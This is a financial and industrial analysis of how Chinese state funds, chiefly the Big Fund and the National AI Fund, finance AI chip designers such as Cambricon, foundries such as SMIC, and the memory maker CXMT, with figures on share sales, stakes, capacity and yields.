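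Cambricon was making heavy losses when it listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's technology board, which accepts companies without profits if they meet other tests. The test Cambricon chose requires an expected value of at least 1.5 billion yuan, annual sales of at least 200 million yuan, and research spending of at least 15% of sales over three years. Cambricon's research spending was 143% of its sales, according to the company's notice in 中国证券报 (2020). Investors still valued it at 25.8 billion yuan, or 58 times its 2019 sales. The state had opened the STAR Market only a year before, largely for companies like Cambricon, so government policy also helped with the listing, without a state fund having to buy the shares.

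The 2023 share sale is the better test of whether private investors would have stayed away. Cambricon's addition to the Entity List in December 2022 had threatened its access to foreign foundries, and the company would lose 848 million yuan in 2023. Less than four months after Cambricon was added to the list, investors paid nearly twice the 2020 price for new shares. Some of these buyers may have managed state money. Even so, it is hard to argue that Cambricon needed the Big Fund to carry its equity risk when it could sell shares under those conditions.

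### Record sales and a warehouse full of parts

Cambricon became profitable in 2025. The table combines figures from the annual report with those for the first nine months of 2026 from *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026).

| Billion yuan | Revenue | Net profit | Research and development | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.71 | −0.85 | 1.12 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | 1.17 | −0.45 | 1.07 | −1.62 |
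| 2025 | 6.50 | 2.06 | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| January to September 2026 | 9.53 | 3.72 | 1.23 | 0.23 |

Cambricon's research spending barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while its revenue grew ninefold. A chip costs roughly the same to design whether the company sells a thousand or a hundred thousand, so as sales grew, most of the extra margin became profit. Cambricon proposed to pay 632 million yuan of its 2025 profit in dividends, which a company short of equity would be unlikely to do.

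Government grants are now a small part of Cambricon's income. They came to about 123 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, or 3% of net profit. They probably mattered more when the company was losing money. In 2024, one-off items, which include grants and investment gains, cut its loss from 865 million to 452 million yuan.

Cambricon had its best quarter as a listed company in the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of 3.53 billion yuan, up 104% on a year earlier (Yicai Global, *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*, 2026). But investors had evidently hoped for more, as the share price fell 37.1% from its high at the end of June to 23 October, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Year-on-year revenue growth had slowed from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second. *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (China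 Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, links the slowdown to limited supply and stronger domestic competition.

At the results meeting on 26 October, an investor asked about a market rumour that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027. Chen replied that the company had never given such a figure and declined to disclose shipments of its newest chip (可, 2026, *明年芯片出货超100万颗？*). Cambricon's revenue target for 2026 is 13.5 billion yuan. To reach it, the company needs about 3.97 billion in the last quarter, 12.5% more than in the third, which looks feasible. Its target of at least 100 billion yuan over 2026 to 2028 is far more ambitious. If it just meets the 2026 target, it will have to average 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, more than three times its 2026 revenue.

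Cambricon appears to be buying parts in expectation of higher sales. Its inventory grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than its sales for those nine months. Its advance payments to suppliers rose from 0.7 billion yuan to 3 billion. Customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, so Cambricon bears nearly all the risk that the parts go unsold. Chen told investors that the company buys based on both firm orders and its own forecasts. It has already written off 502 million yuan in 2026, mostly on aging raw materials it had stockpiled earlier.

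A chip designer can hold a large inventory even when its accelerators are in short supply, because each accelerator needs all of its parts. If HBM or packaging capacity is scarce, finished processor dies remain in inventory. Cambricon hasn't published an inventory breakdown that would confirm this.

Cambricon's suppliers finance much of this stockpile. Since the end of 2025, the company's unpaid bills and notes payable (written promises to pay on a fixed date) have grown by 5.7 billion yuan, equal to more than three fifths of the 9 billion yuan increase in its inventory and advance payments. If the creditors include foundries or packagers in which the Big Fund owns shares, the fund's equity is indirectly helping to finance Cambricon's inventory. This link is plausible but unproven, because Cambricon doesn't name the creditors in its accounts and suppliers can often sell such notes to a bank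 for cash.

Cambricon's employees may also provide some money, as Huawei's do. Under Cambricon's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026), staff can earn the right to buy up to 5 million shares at 750 yuan each, which would bring in 3.75 billion yuan if they bought them all. The first grant covers 945 people, about 85% of the company's roughly 1,100 employees.

### The National AI Fund

The industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Fund in January 2025, according to BCCCI's *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*. The partnership has a thirteen-year term, and The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) names its state-backed manager as Guozhi Investment.

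Nearly all of the National AI Fund's 60.06 billion yuan comes from Big Fund III. On the business site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) identified Big Fund III as the sole limited partner, contributing 60 billion yuan. The remaining 60 million yuan, or 0.1%, would therefore come from the manager, the only other partner in the registry data cited in Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025).

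The TMTPost article describes the 60 billion as already "injected". It is more likely a commitment, since it equals 17% of Big Fund III's registered capital, and much of that capital isn't due for years.

Guozhi Investment chooses the National AI Fund's investments, and the fund's scope is much wider than chips. It covers computing power, algorithms, data and AI applications, with a preference for small, early investments. Press reports that treat it and the Big Fund as one fund are therefore misleading about who chooses the investments and what they are for. The National AI Fund can back a developer of AI models, which would be an unusual investment for a chip fund. For instance, The Information files its reports on the 2026 funding round of DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, under the National AI Fund.

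### The state's bets on smaller designers

Big Fund III's AI computing arm, which is probably the National AI Fund, has backed at least three designers. TrendForce named them in August 2026 but did not give the size or price of the stakes.

YunSilicon designs chips that pass data between accelerators. These chips matter most in training, when thousands of processors work on one model and must repeatedly combine their results. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every processor or group of processors may have to share 140 gigabytes of corrections after each step. This takes almost three seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, and the processors can be idle for part of that time. Chinese accelerators are slower than Nvidia's best chips, so Chinese developers generally need more of them and benefit more from better connections.

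TsingMicro works on computing in memory, a design that does some of the arithmetic where the numbers are stored. The potential gain is large because processors running language models spend so much time waiting for data from memory. But TsingMicro's chips are for models that run on phones and other devices, and they won't replace Ascend in data centres soon.

The third company's business is the closest to Huawei's and Cambricon's. TrendForce calls it Beijing Aijieko Xin and describes its products as general-purpose AI accelerators and chips for generative AI. The English name looks like a transliteration ending in *xin*, the Chinese word for chip. The company is little known under that name.

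TrendForce describes the choice of three different technologies as a way to spread risk. That makes sense for a fund that can't know which design will succeed, but it also means the fund is mostly investing in technology that may become useful later. None of the three companies is known as a major supplier of chips for training frontier models.

The better-known challengers to Nvidia have relied on venture capital, local governments and, increasingly, the stock market. The results below come from 中国证券报 and Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

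| Designer | Stock market | Recent results |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | Shanghai | Revenue of 14.96 billion yuan and profit of 2.85 billion in January to September 2026 |
| MetaX | Shanghai, Hong Kong planned | Forecast revenue of 2.5 to 3.1 billion yuan and profit of 0.6 to 0.7 billion for the same period |
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, Hong Kong planned | Revenue up 147% in the first half of 2026 |
| Biren | Hong Kong | Revenue up 207% in 2025 |
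| Enflame | Applied to list in Shanghai | Forecast growth in revenue of 259% to 289% for the first half of 2026 |

TrendForce's account of the Big Fund's main investments does not mention the AI processor makers Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren or Iluvatar CoreX. The account is selective, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the fund has no small or indirect stakes in them. Enflame may be an exception, since news reports on its fundraising have named the Big Fund and the internet company Tencent among its backers. Enflame, too, is now turning to public investors, as shown by its April 2026 reply to the Shanghai exchange's questions.

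State owners other than the Big Fund are easier to find. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has an interest in two of the most valuable AI chip designers in China, Cambricon and Hygon, which it acquired without the Big Fund's help. It holds this interest through Zhongke Suanyuan, which co-founded Cambricon and is the largest shareholder in the server maker Sugon, itself Hygon's largest shareholder. Private investors have also backed AI chip designers. In January 2024 The Information reported that HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital, had invested in a Chinese rival of Nvidia, apparently Iluvatar CoreX.

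These companies no longer look short of capital. Hygon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (海光信息, 2026), lists dividends of 557 million yuan for the year. MetaX's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (沐曦股份, 2026), includes a plan to sell shares in Hong Kong, and TrendForce reported a similar plan at Moore Threads.

### Why a designer needs less state equity than a factory

The latest round at SMIC South, worth about 54 billion yuan, is more than six times what Cambricon has raised in all three of its share sales and about 46 times Cambricon's 2025 research budget. Venture funds and ordinary stock-market investors can cover a designer's losses, but they can rarely provide that much.

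A designer is also a better investment than a foundry. If its chip succeeds, sales can multiply with hardly any further spending on design, as they did at Cambricon in 2025. A foundry needs nearly twice as many machines to double its output, and it has to buy them first. Cambricon shares bought at the 2020 listing were worth about 21 times their purchase price by October 2026, allowing for the bonus shares the company proposed in 2026.

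The state has another reason to prefer factories. A foundry can make chips for Huawei, Cambricon and a dozen start-ups, and if one designer fails, another can use the same machines. The Big Fund supports all of these designers by owning part of the foundry, without guessing which design is best.

The designers' record mostly fits this explanation. Cambricon lost 1.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 2024 and still found buyers for its shares. Huawei never needed outside shareholders. But the investors weren't acting in a free market, and designers can manage without a state shareholder partly because state policy brings them customers. US controls and Beijing's own decisions have kept out many of Nvidia's chips, and the Chinese government encourages companies to use domestic ones. TrendForce expected Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

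Cambricon, however, had 11.7 billion yuan tied up in inventory in September 2026, ten times its research spending for 2025. When supply is short, a designer has to pay early and hold large reserves, so its capital needs become more like a manufacturer's. Cambricon has so far met them with retained profit, new shares and supplier credit. A young company with no profits and little credit would struggle to do the same, even with a good design, and could be among the last to get manufacturing capacity. State equity may be most valuable to firms like Beijing Aijieko Xin at that stage.

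## Financing the factories that make AI processors

SMIC now makes most of the processor dies that Chinese designers can't order from TSMC. The Big Fund owns shares in SMIC's listed parent company and in several of the project companies that run its plants. About half of the money the fund has agreed to put into the project companies is for SMIC South, the Shanghai subsidiary that makes advanced processors. The other half went to plants with older technology, which don't make the main dies of AI accelerators.

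### What the fund owns in SMIC

Foundries label their production processes in nanometres. The number no longer matches the size of any part of a transistor, but a smaller number still means a denser, more advanced chip.

The table's figures come mainly from SMIC's announcements. SMM's *SMIC Holdings, National Integrated Circuit Fund II and Yizhuang State Investment* (2020) gives the terms for SMIC Jingcheng, and the price of the Shenzhen stake comes from Fangda Partners, the fund's law firm in that deal. The stakes in SMIC and SMIC South are the latest figures, and the others date from the original deals.

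| Company | Process | Phase and date | Amount agreed | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC (parent) | all | I, 2015 | HK$3.1 billion | 2.63% left by June 2026 |
| SMIC (parent) | all | II, 2020 | 3.5 billion yuan | 1.49% |
| SMNC, Beijing | 28–65 nm | I, 2016 and 2017 | US$1.54 billion | 32% until June 2026 |
| SMIC South, Shanghai | 14 nm and below | I, 2018 | US$0.95 billion | 9.39% |
| SMIC South, Shanghai | 14 nm and below | II, 2020 | US$1.50 billion | 14.89% |
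| SMIC South, Shanghai | 14 nm and below | III, December 2025 | US$1.83 billion | 8.36% |
| SMIC Jingcheng, Beijing | 28 nm and above | II, 2020 | US$1.22 billion | 24.49% |
| SMIC Oriental, Shanghai | 28 nm and above | II, 2021 | US$0.92 billion | 16.77% |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 28 nm and above | II, 2021 | US$0.53 billion | 22% |

SMIC South accounts for US$4.28 billion of this and the four older-technology companies for US$4.21 billion. Before Phase III joined, the older plants had received 63% of the money.

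Phase III still finances factories, though its known deals suggest it has stopped financing those that make older chips. TrendForce describes this shift but omits Phase III's stake in SMIC South, which costs about 13 billion yuan, roughly 17 times as much as the two deals for which TrendForce gives amounts.

### Which plants make Ascend and Cambricon dies

SMIC doesn't disclose which plant makes which customer's chips, but it is fairly safe to infer that SMIC South makes Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's data-centre chips. These chips need a process of about 7 nanometres. SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020) describes SMIC South as the company's plant for 14 nanometres and below, and Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) identifies it as the subsidiary that runs the 7-nanometre process. In 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian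 firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor on its second-generation 7-nanometre process, called N+2. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon relied mainly on the same process.

TechInsights also found dies made by TSMC, rather than SMIC, inside Ascend chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for intermediaries who passed them on to Huawei. Huawei could sell accelerators from this stock for some time, so its early Ascend sales are a poor guide to how many dies SMIC could make.

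The older plants make chips other than AI processors. SMNC's processes cover ordinary logic, radio chips, high-voltage chips and chips with built-in memory, according to TrendForce. A server full of accelerators needs many such parts, for instance to regulate power, but their supply doesn't limit how many accelerators China can build.

### The Beijing buyout

SMIC founded SMNC in July 2013. The Big Fund invested US$636 million in SMNC in 2016 and US$900 million in 2017. Because SMIC owned 51% of SMNC, it counted all of the plant's sales as its own, although the fund and four Beijing investors owned the other 49%.

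The plant became much more profitable as its machines aged. TrendForce explains that SMIC had written off many of the expensive tools by 2024 or 2025, because the plant's first production lines opened in 2013 and 2014 and more followed after 2016. Revenue grew by 12% in 2024, to 13 billion yuan, while net profit nearly tripled, from 585 million yuan to 1.68 billion. Almost half of that profit belonged to the outside investors.

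SMIC agreed in September 2025 to buy them out. The deal then went through these steps:

1. An appraiser valued the whole of SMNC at 82.9 billion yuan as of 31 August 2025. That was nearly twice its net assets of 41.8 billion, and it put the outsiders' 49% at 40.6 billion.
2. SMIC offered to pay entirely in new Shanghai-listed shares, at 74.20 yuan each. The rules set a floor of 80% of the average market price over the previous 20, 60 or 120 trading days, and the parties chose the 120-day average, which gave the lowest price.
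3. Dividing 40.6 billion yuan by 74.20 gave 547,182,073 shares. The Big Fund was due 357 million of them for its 32%, worth 26.5 billion yuan at the agreed price.
4. SMIC's independent shareholders, the Shanghai exchange and China's securities regulator approved the deal, the last of them on 21 May 2026.
5. The Beijing registry transferred the 49% to SMIC on 12 June, and the sellers received their shares on 23 June.

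The low issue price of 74.20 yuan favoured the sellers. According to SMIC's circular, it was 39.4% below the market price on 29 December 2025, the day the parties fixed the final terms. At that day's market price, the fund's new shares were worth about 43.8 billion yuan, compared with 26.5 billion at the issue price. The sellers also gave no guarantee of SMNC's future profits, and SMIC has no right to return the company to them if it does badly.

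The fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, Cao (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. The largest is a Hong Kong nominee company that holds shares for many investors. Among holders named in their own right, the fund ranks second, behind the state telecoms group CICT, which holds 13.5%.

Sources differ on the size of the fund's stake in SMIC. In December 2025 SMIC expected Phase I to end up with 740 million shares, or 8.66%. TrendForce gave 9.25%, apparently because it divided by the number of shares before the new issue. The actual figure was 582 million shares, or 6.80%, because the fund sold or otherwise disposed of tradable shares while it waited for new ones, reducing its Hong Kong holding from 383 million shares to 225 million.

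### What the swap did to risk, profit and capacity

The table shows what SMIC's 2024 results would have been if it had already owned all of SMNC. The figures come from SMIC's completion filing, and the accounting firm EY reviewed them. The last row adds up the profit attributable to Phase I's shares in both companies.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I's direct stake in SMNC | 32% | none |
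| Phase I's stake in SMIC | 2.92% | 6.80% |
| SMIC's revenue, 2024 | 57.8 billion yuan | 57.8 billion yuan |
| SMIC's total net profit, 2024 | 5.37 billion yuan | 5.37 billion yuan |
| Part belonging to SMIC's shareholders | 3.70 billion yuan | 4.52 billion yuan |
| Earnings per share | 0.46 yuan | 0.53 yuan |
| Profit attached to Phase I's shares | 0.65 billion yuan | 0.31 billion yuan |

Profit attributable to SMIC's shareholders rose 22%, although the group's total profit did not change. Profit per share rose only about 15% because there were more shares. The fund's portion of the profit fell by half because the deal priced SMNC at 49 times its 2024 profit, while SMIC's shares, even at 74.20 yuan, were priced at 161 times their earnings. The fund exchanged a larger claim on current earnings for shares whose value depends much more on growth.

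In return, the Big Fund got shares it can sell. They were worth 26.5 billion yuan (about US$3.9 billion), roughly two and a half times the US$1.54 billion it had invested. The value of its holding now depends on all of SMIC rather than one plant, including the new factories that still have years of heavy depreciation ahead, and SMIC's stock is very highly priced.

Phase I also has only about 27 months to sell the new shares, which make up 14% of all SMIC's Shanghai-listed shares, according to its own notice (China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, 2026). It can't sell them until June 2027, and its registration as a company runs until 25 September 2029. Phase I could ask for an extension or transfer the shares to another state body.

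The swap added no production capacity, because SMIC raised no cash, bought no machines and already controlled the plant. Cao quotes a consultant, Lu Kelin, who saw the deal as a response to SMIC's shortage of capacity, but the deal can ease that shortage only indirectly. SMIC no longer needs to consider outside shareholders when deciding what SMNC makes, and it can use all of SMNC's profits to build elsewhere.

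SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) gives a profit of US$677 million for its shareholders in the first half of 2026, up 111%, and attributes the rise to more wafers, higher prices and a better mix of products. The buyout was not the cause. SMIC owned the extra 49% of SMNC for less than three weeks of that period, which would have added about US$8 million at SMNC's 2025 rate of profit. One-off items, mostly gains on investments held by affiliated companies, contributed US$243 million, and without them the increase was 63%.

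### SMIC South

The fund first invested in SMIC South in 2018, when Phase I paid US$946.5 million for a 27% stake, as Caixin Global's *Government Cash Fires Up Chinese Chipmaker’s New Plant* (2018) reported. By mid-2020 the plant could process 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nanometres, and SMIC planned to expand it to 35,000 a month at 14 nanometres and below, at a total cost of US$9.06 billion. Shareholders were to supply US$6.5 billion of this and lenders US$2.56 billion, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

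The outside shareholders in China's most important plant for AI processors are all state-backed. They are the three phases of the Big Fund and four Shanghai investment vehicles, two of which joined in the latest round. Phase I also owns a tenth of one of the Shanghai funds. No private company or venture fund holds a direct stake in the plant. This is consistent with the idea that the state carries a risk others would not, but it doesn't prove that private investors would have refused, since they may never have been offered a stake.

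SMIC controls the plant with only 41.56% of the shares because it nominates four of the seven directors. Phases I and II of the Big Fund nominate one each. Under the 2020 agreement, the board had to agree unanimously to admit new investors or change the registered capital, so each of the fund's directors could veto either decision. Phase III is paying US$1.83 billion and gets a seat on the supervisory board but no director.

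SMIC South also made a profit of 3.67 billion yuan in 2023 and 3.93 billion in 2024, according to SMIC's December 2025 filing. Its 2024 profit and SMNC's totaled 5.61 billion yuan, slightly more than the profit of the whole SMIC group. Leaving aside sales within the group, its other businesses must have made a small combined loss.

The plant's profits are odd because its yields are supposed to be poor. One likely explanation is that foundries usually charge by the wafer, so the designer pays for the faulty dies. Customers who can't use TSMC will also accept high prices, and grants may help, though SMIC doesn't publish a breakdown. The fund took its largest risks on the plant in 2018 and 2020, when the process was unproven. By the time Phase III invested, the plant had been profitable for at least two years, and Phase III paid more than twice as much per unit of registered capital as the fund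 had paid earlier.

The latest round should finance more capacity, but it's hard to know how much. SMIC says the round is meant to reduce SMIC South's debts relative to its assets. The shareholders had to pay 40% of the US$7.78 billion by the end of 2025 and have until the end of 2026 to pay the rest. The 2020 plan works out at about US$260 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. At that rate, the new money would buy capacity for 30,000 more wafers a month. The real number is surely lower, because some of the money may replace loans and 7-nanometre wafers need more machine time than 14-nanometre ones.

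### Making 7-nanometre chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer with light. The narrowest line it can print is roughly k × wavelength ÷ aperture, where the aperture measures how widely the lens gathers light and k can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines SMIC can use have an aperture of 1.35 and use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so the narrowest line they can print in one exposure is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Since each line needs a gap of the same width, the pattern repeats every 72 nanometres at best, and closer to every 80 in practice.

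The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print this in one exposure because their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. Export controls have kept these machines out of China, so SMIC uses repeated patterning. One common version works like this:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines 80 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film and etch it off the horizontal surfaces, which leaves a narrow wall on each side of every line.
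3. The factory removes the original lines. Two walls remain for each line, 40 nanometres apart.
4. For still finer patterns, it repeats the coating and etching on the walls and gets four lines for each original one.
5. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Each layer now takes several rounds of coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, so wafers spend longer in the factory and a plant with the same machines finishes fewer of them. Each round must also line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and can add defects. If each of 30 extra steps spoiled 1% of the dies, 26% would be lost.

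But TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV machines and sold them in huge numbers, while Intel lost years trying to get a comparable process to work. The lack of EUV machines therefore can't be the only reason for SMIC's low yields. SMIC also has less experience with the process, and US controls limit its access to other foreign tools and to the engineers who maintain them.

Repeated patterning gets harder below 7 nanometres, where more layers need it and the alignment has to be tighter. TechInsights reported in December 2025 that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip on a newer process, N+3. It found N+3 denser than N+2, but still much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. So SMIC can go beyond 7 nanometres without EUV, though a phone chip is much easier to make than an accelerator.

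### Estimates of capacity and yield

SMIC publishes neither the capacity nor the yield of its 7-nanometre lines. The best-known outside estimates date from 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis models chip factories partly from their equipment purchases, while the Financial Times and Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

| Quantity | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
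| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | about 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, about 60,000 in 2026 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
| SMIC's 7 nm capacity | to double in 2026 | Financial Times, August 2025 |
| Yield of Huawei's latest Ascend chips | close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier | Financial Times, February 2025 |
| Yield of Cambricon's main chips | about 20% | Bloomberg, December 2025 |

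The first two estimates both show growth, but SemiAnalysis expected an increase of a third in 2026 rather than a doubling. Even 45,000 wafers a month would be only about a tenth of SMIC's total capacity in late 2025, counting its smaller wafers as their equivalent in larger ones. The lines that make Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips also make phone processors. Cambricon rejected the Bloomberg report as misleading. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but the yield figure does rest on anonymous sources.

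Die size explains much of the difficulty. In the simplest model of yield, defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, so the share of good dies is e to the power of −(area × defects per unit of area). At 0.15 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 86% for a phone processor of one square centimetre but 41% for an accelerator die of six square centimetres made on the same line. SMIC could therefore make enough processors for Huawei's phones and still have to discard most of its Ascend dies.

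By the same formula, a 20% yield on a die of that size means 0.27 defects per square centimetre, nearly twice as many. Huawei and Cambricon used the same process, so the figures probably measure different things. Designers often switch off the faulty cores on a die and sell it as a slower product, so the yield depends on how many faults they tolerate. Huawei had also had more time to adapt its designs to SMIC's process.

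A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 dies of six square centimetres, of which 18 are usable at a yield of 20% and 36 at 40%. On a line that processes 10,000 wafers a month, raising yield from 20% to 40% adds as many usable dies as building a second line of the same size, which would cost at least US$2.6 billion at the 2020 rate. Equity that funds production at low yield while engineers improve it can therefore raise output as much as equity that buys machines.

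SMIC's 2026 results suggest that output has grown since these estimates. First-quarter revenue was US$2.5 billion, with a gross margin of 20.1%, according to the company's report in 中国证券报. In the second quarter, SMIC (2026) reported revenue of US$3 billion and a margin of 25.3%, and forecast a margin of 26% to 28% for the third. Depreciation and amortisation in the first half were 32% higher than a year earlier, so SMIC has clearly started using many new machines. The results support the claim that advanced capacity is growing, but they don't confirm any particular figure, because SMIC doesn't report 7-nanometre chips separately and a worldwide surge in demand has raised prices for other chips too.

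### Huawei-linked factories outside the Big Fund

Huawei also appears to be getting its own supply of dies from factories in which the Big Fund has no known stake. Official documents establish only part of this. The US government put the Shenzhen chipmaker PXW on the Entity List, and two years later added Pensun and SwaySure, both in Shenzhen, and Si'En in Qingdao. SwaySure makes memory, and the others make or plan to make other chips. The listings show what the US government suspects about these companies, but not how many chips they make.

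Reports of links to Huawei come mainly from the press and the American chip industry. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that a former Huawei executive ran PXW and that Huawei was expected to buy most of its output. In 2023 it reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, had warned that Huawei was building a hidden network of factories with about US$30 billion of state support. The association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers, so they had reasons to raise the alarm.

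The Financial Times later published two reports on factories for AI processors. In May 2025 it published satellite images of three new sites in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen. People familiar with the project said that Huawei ran one of them to make 7-nanometre phone and Ascend chips. The images are good evidence that the buildings exist, but not of who runs them or what they produce. In August 2025 the newspaper reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI processors would start production by the end of the year and two more in 2026, and that the three together could exceed SMIC's comparable capacity. The newspaper could not establish who owned the plants. Huawei denied that it planned to open its own chip factories.

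If the August report was right, the Big Fund may soon have shares in only about half of China's capacity for advanced processor dies. But new plants rarely reach their planned output in the first year, and the staff at these plants have to learn the same difficult process with machines that SMIC also wants. SMIC South already has audited profits and has been in production for several years.

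## Financing the memory makers CXMT and YMTC

The Big Fund part-owns both of China's large memory makers. Phase II holds almost 8% of CXMT, the country's main DRAM producer, and about a quarter of each of two CXMT factory companies. Phases I and II together reportedly hold about 23% of YMTC. CXMT currently matters more for AI accelerators because HBM is made of DRAM dies. CXMT's listing on the STAR Market in July 2026 has made its finances much easier to follow.

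CXMT runs three factories in Hefei and Beijing and ranks fourth in the world by DRAM capacity, far behind the third-largest maker. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 94% of world DRAM sales in 2024, while CXMT had about 4% in the second quarter of 2025.

### From city project to outside investors

CXMT files its reports under its Chinese name, 长鑫科技. It was founded in June 2016 with registered capital of 10 million yuan. Private founders controlled it until Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, took control through a city investment company. The investment company built the plant and provided loans and guarantees, while CXMT did the research. In 2018 the investment company gave CXMT the buildings as a capital contribution.

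The city closely monitored CXMT's spending. According to 长鑫科技's first reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange, CXMT had to report its spending and spending plans every week, and city staff took part in purchasing. An equipment lease in 2019 went to the city's state-assets commission for approval.

By late 2020 CXMT needed outside money, and the investors it approached wanted the founders and the original shareholders to stay committed. The city reorganised the ownership in three steps:

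1. In October its investment company sold 35.26% of CXMT to a company owned by Hefei's economic development zone for 7 billion yuan.
2. In November the city and the zone moved 69.01% of CXMT into Qinghui Jidian, a partnership they had just founded with CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming.
3. In December Big Fund II bought new shares, together with a Xiaomi fund, China Life's investment arm and others. Qinghui Jidian's stake fell to 38.59%.

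CXMT announced its first mass-produced DRAM in 2019, the year before the Big Fund invested, so Hefei had carried the earliest risk, that the company might never make a working DRAM chip.

The October sale suggests that Big Fund II paid about 1.05 yuan per unit of registered capital. At that price, the 4.76 billion units it held at the start of 2022 would have cost 5.0 billion yuan. The estimate is probably close, because the same price gives round sums for other early investors, such as 500 million yuan for China Life. On this basis, the December round raised about 16 billion yuan, almost a third of it from the fund.

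### Later rounds

| Date | Investors | Price, yuan per share | New money, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Big Fund II, Xiaomi's fund, China Life and others | about 1.05 | about 16 |
| February 2022 | 20 investors, including Alibaba, several insurers and two foreign companies | 2.22 | 18.6 |
| June 2024 | Funds linked to Hefei, investment arms of five state banks, the chip designer GigaDevice and others | 2.61 | 10.8 |
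| June 2025 | Alibaba's cloud company and two others | 2.63 | 6.4 |
| July 2026 | Stock-market listing | 8.66 | 57.9 |

The first row is the estimate above. The table leaves out new shares that CXMT sold in 2021. Before June 2023 CXMT had units of registered capital rather than shares, but the two are almost exactly equivalent.

In February 2022, 14 months after the fund invested in CXMT, private and foreign investors paid twice as much per share as the fund had. Private investors were thus willing to buy in fairly soon, at least while memory prices were good. Memory prices then collapsed, and when CXMT next sold shares, in 2024, nearly three quarters of the money came from Hefei-linked funds and the state banks. GigaDevice, which Zhu founded, put in another 1.5 billion yuan. No large private customer returned until 2025, when Alibaba's cloud company paid 6.1 billion yuan for shares priced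 just 18% above the 2022 level.

Big Fund II didn't buy shares in the parent company in these later rounds, but it received some for free. In March 2023 CXMT converted part of its reserves into 5.06 billion new units. It gave 4.56 billion to an employee shareholding partnership and 496 million to the fund. The fund's units were worth about 1.1 billion yuan at the 2022 price and kept its stake at 9.80%. An Anhui provincial investor that had owned as much as the fund received nothing, and its stake fell to 8.88%. The fund had apparently negotiated protection against dilution that other shareholders lacked.

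Investors in unlisted Chinese companies often negotiate a right to sell their shares back if the company fails to list by an agreed date. With such a right, the fund would have carried less risk than an ordinary shareholder, as long as whoever had promised to buy the shares could pay. The history of share sales in CXMT's draft prospectus mentions no buyback right for the fund, though a separate agreement could contain one.

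### The larger investment is in two factories

Most of the fund's money in CXMT is in project companies. The table uses figures from 长鑫科技's draft prospectus of December 2025.

| Project company | Registered capital, billion yuan | Big Fund II | CXMT and its affiliates | Investors that vote with CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changxin Xinqiao, Hefei | 53.95 | 26.99% | 30.68% | 42.33% |
| Changxin Jidian, Beijing | 50.85 | 24.67% | 31.72% | 43.60% |

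The fund's share of the registered capital is 14.6 billion yuan in the Hefei company and 12.5 billion in the Beijing company. Both companies' net assets were slightly below their registered capital in mid-2025, after some losses, so shareholders probably paid about one yuan for each yuan of registered capital. In that case, the fund put about 27 billion yuan into the factories, more than five times what it paid for its shares in the parent.

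Including its investment in the parent, Phase II has put about 32 billion yuan into CXMT. That is 16% of the 199.9 billion that Phase II's shareholders had paid in by then, out of 204.15 billion promised. Phase II has invested about as much in SMIC and SMIC's project companies. Its stake in Changxin Xinqiao alone seems to have cost more than its US$1.5 billion investment in SMIC South.

Outside investors in CXMT's factory subsidiaries supply most of the group's equity. At the end of September 2025 the group had 130 billion yuan of equity, of which 49 billion belonged to the parent's shareholders. The other 81 billion belonged to outside shareholders in the subsidiaries, and the Big Fund held about a third of that.

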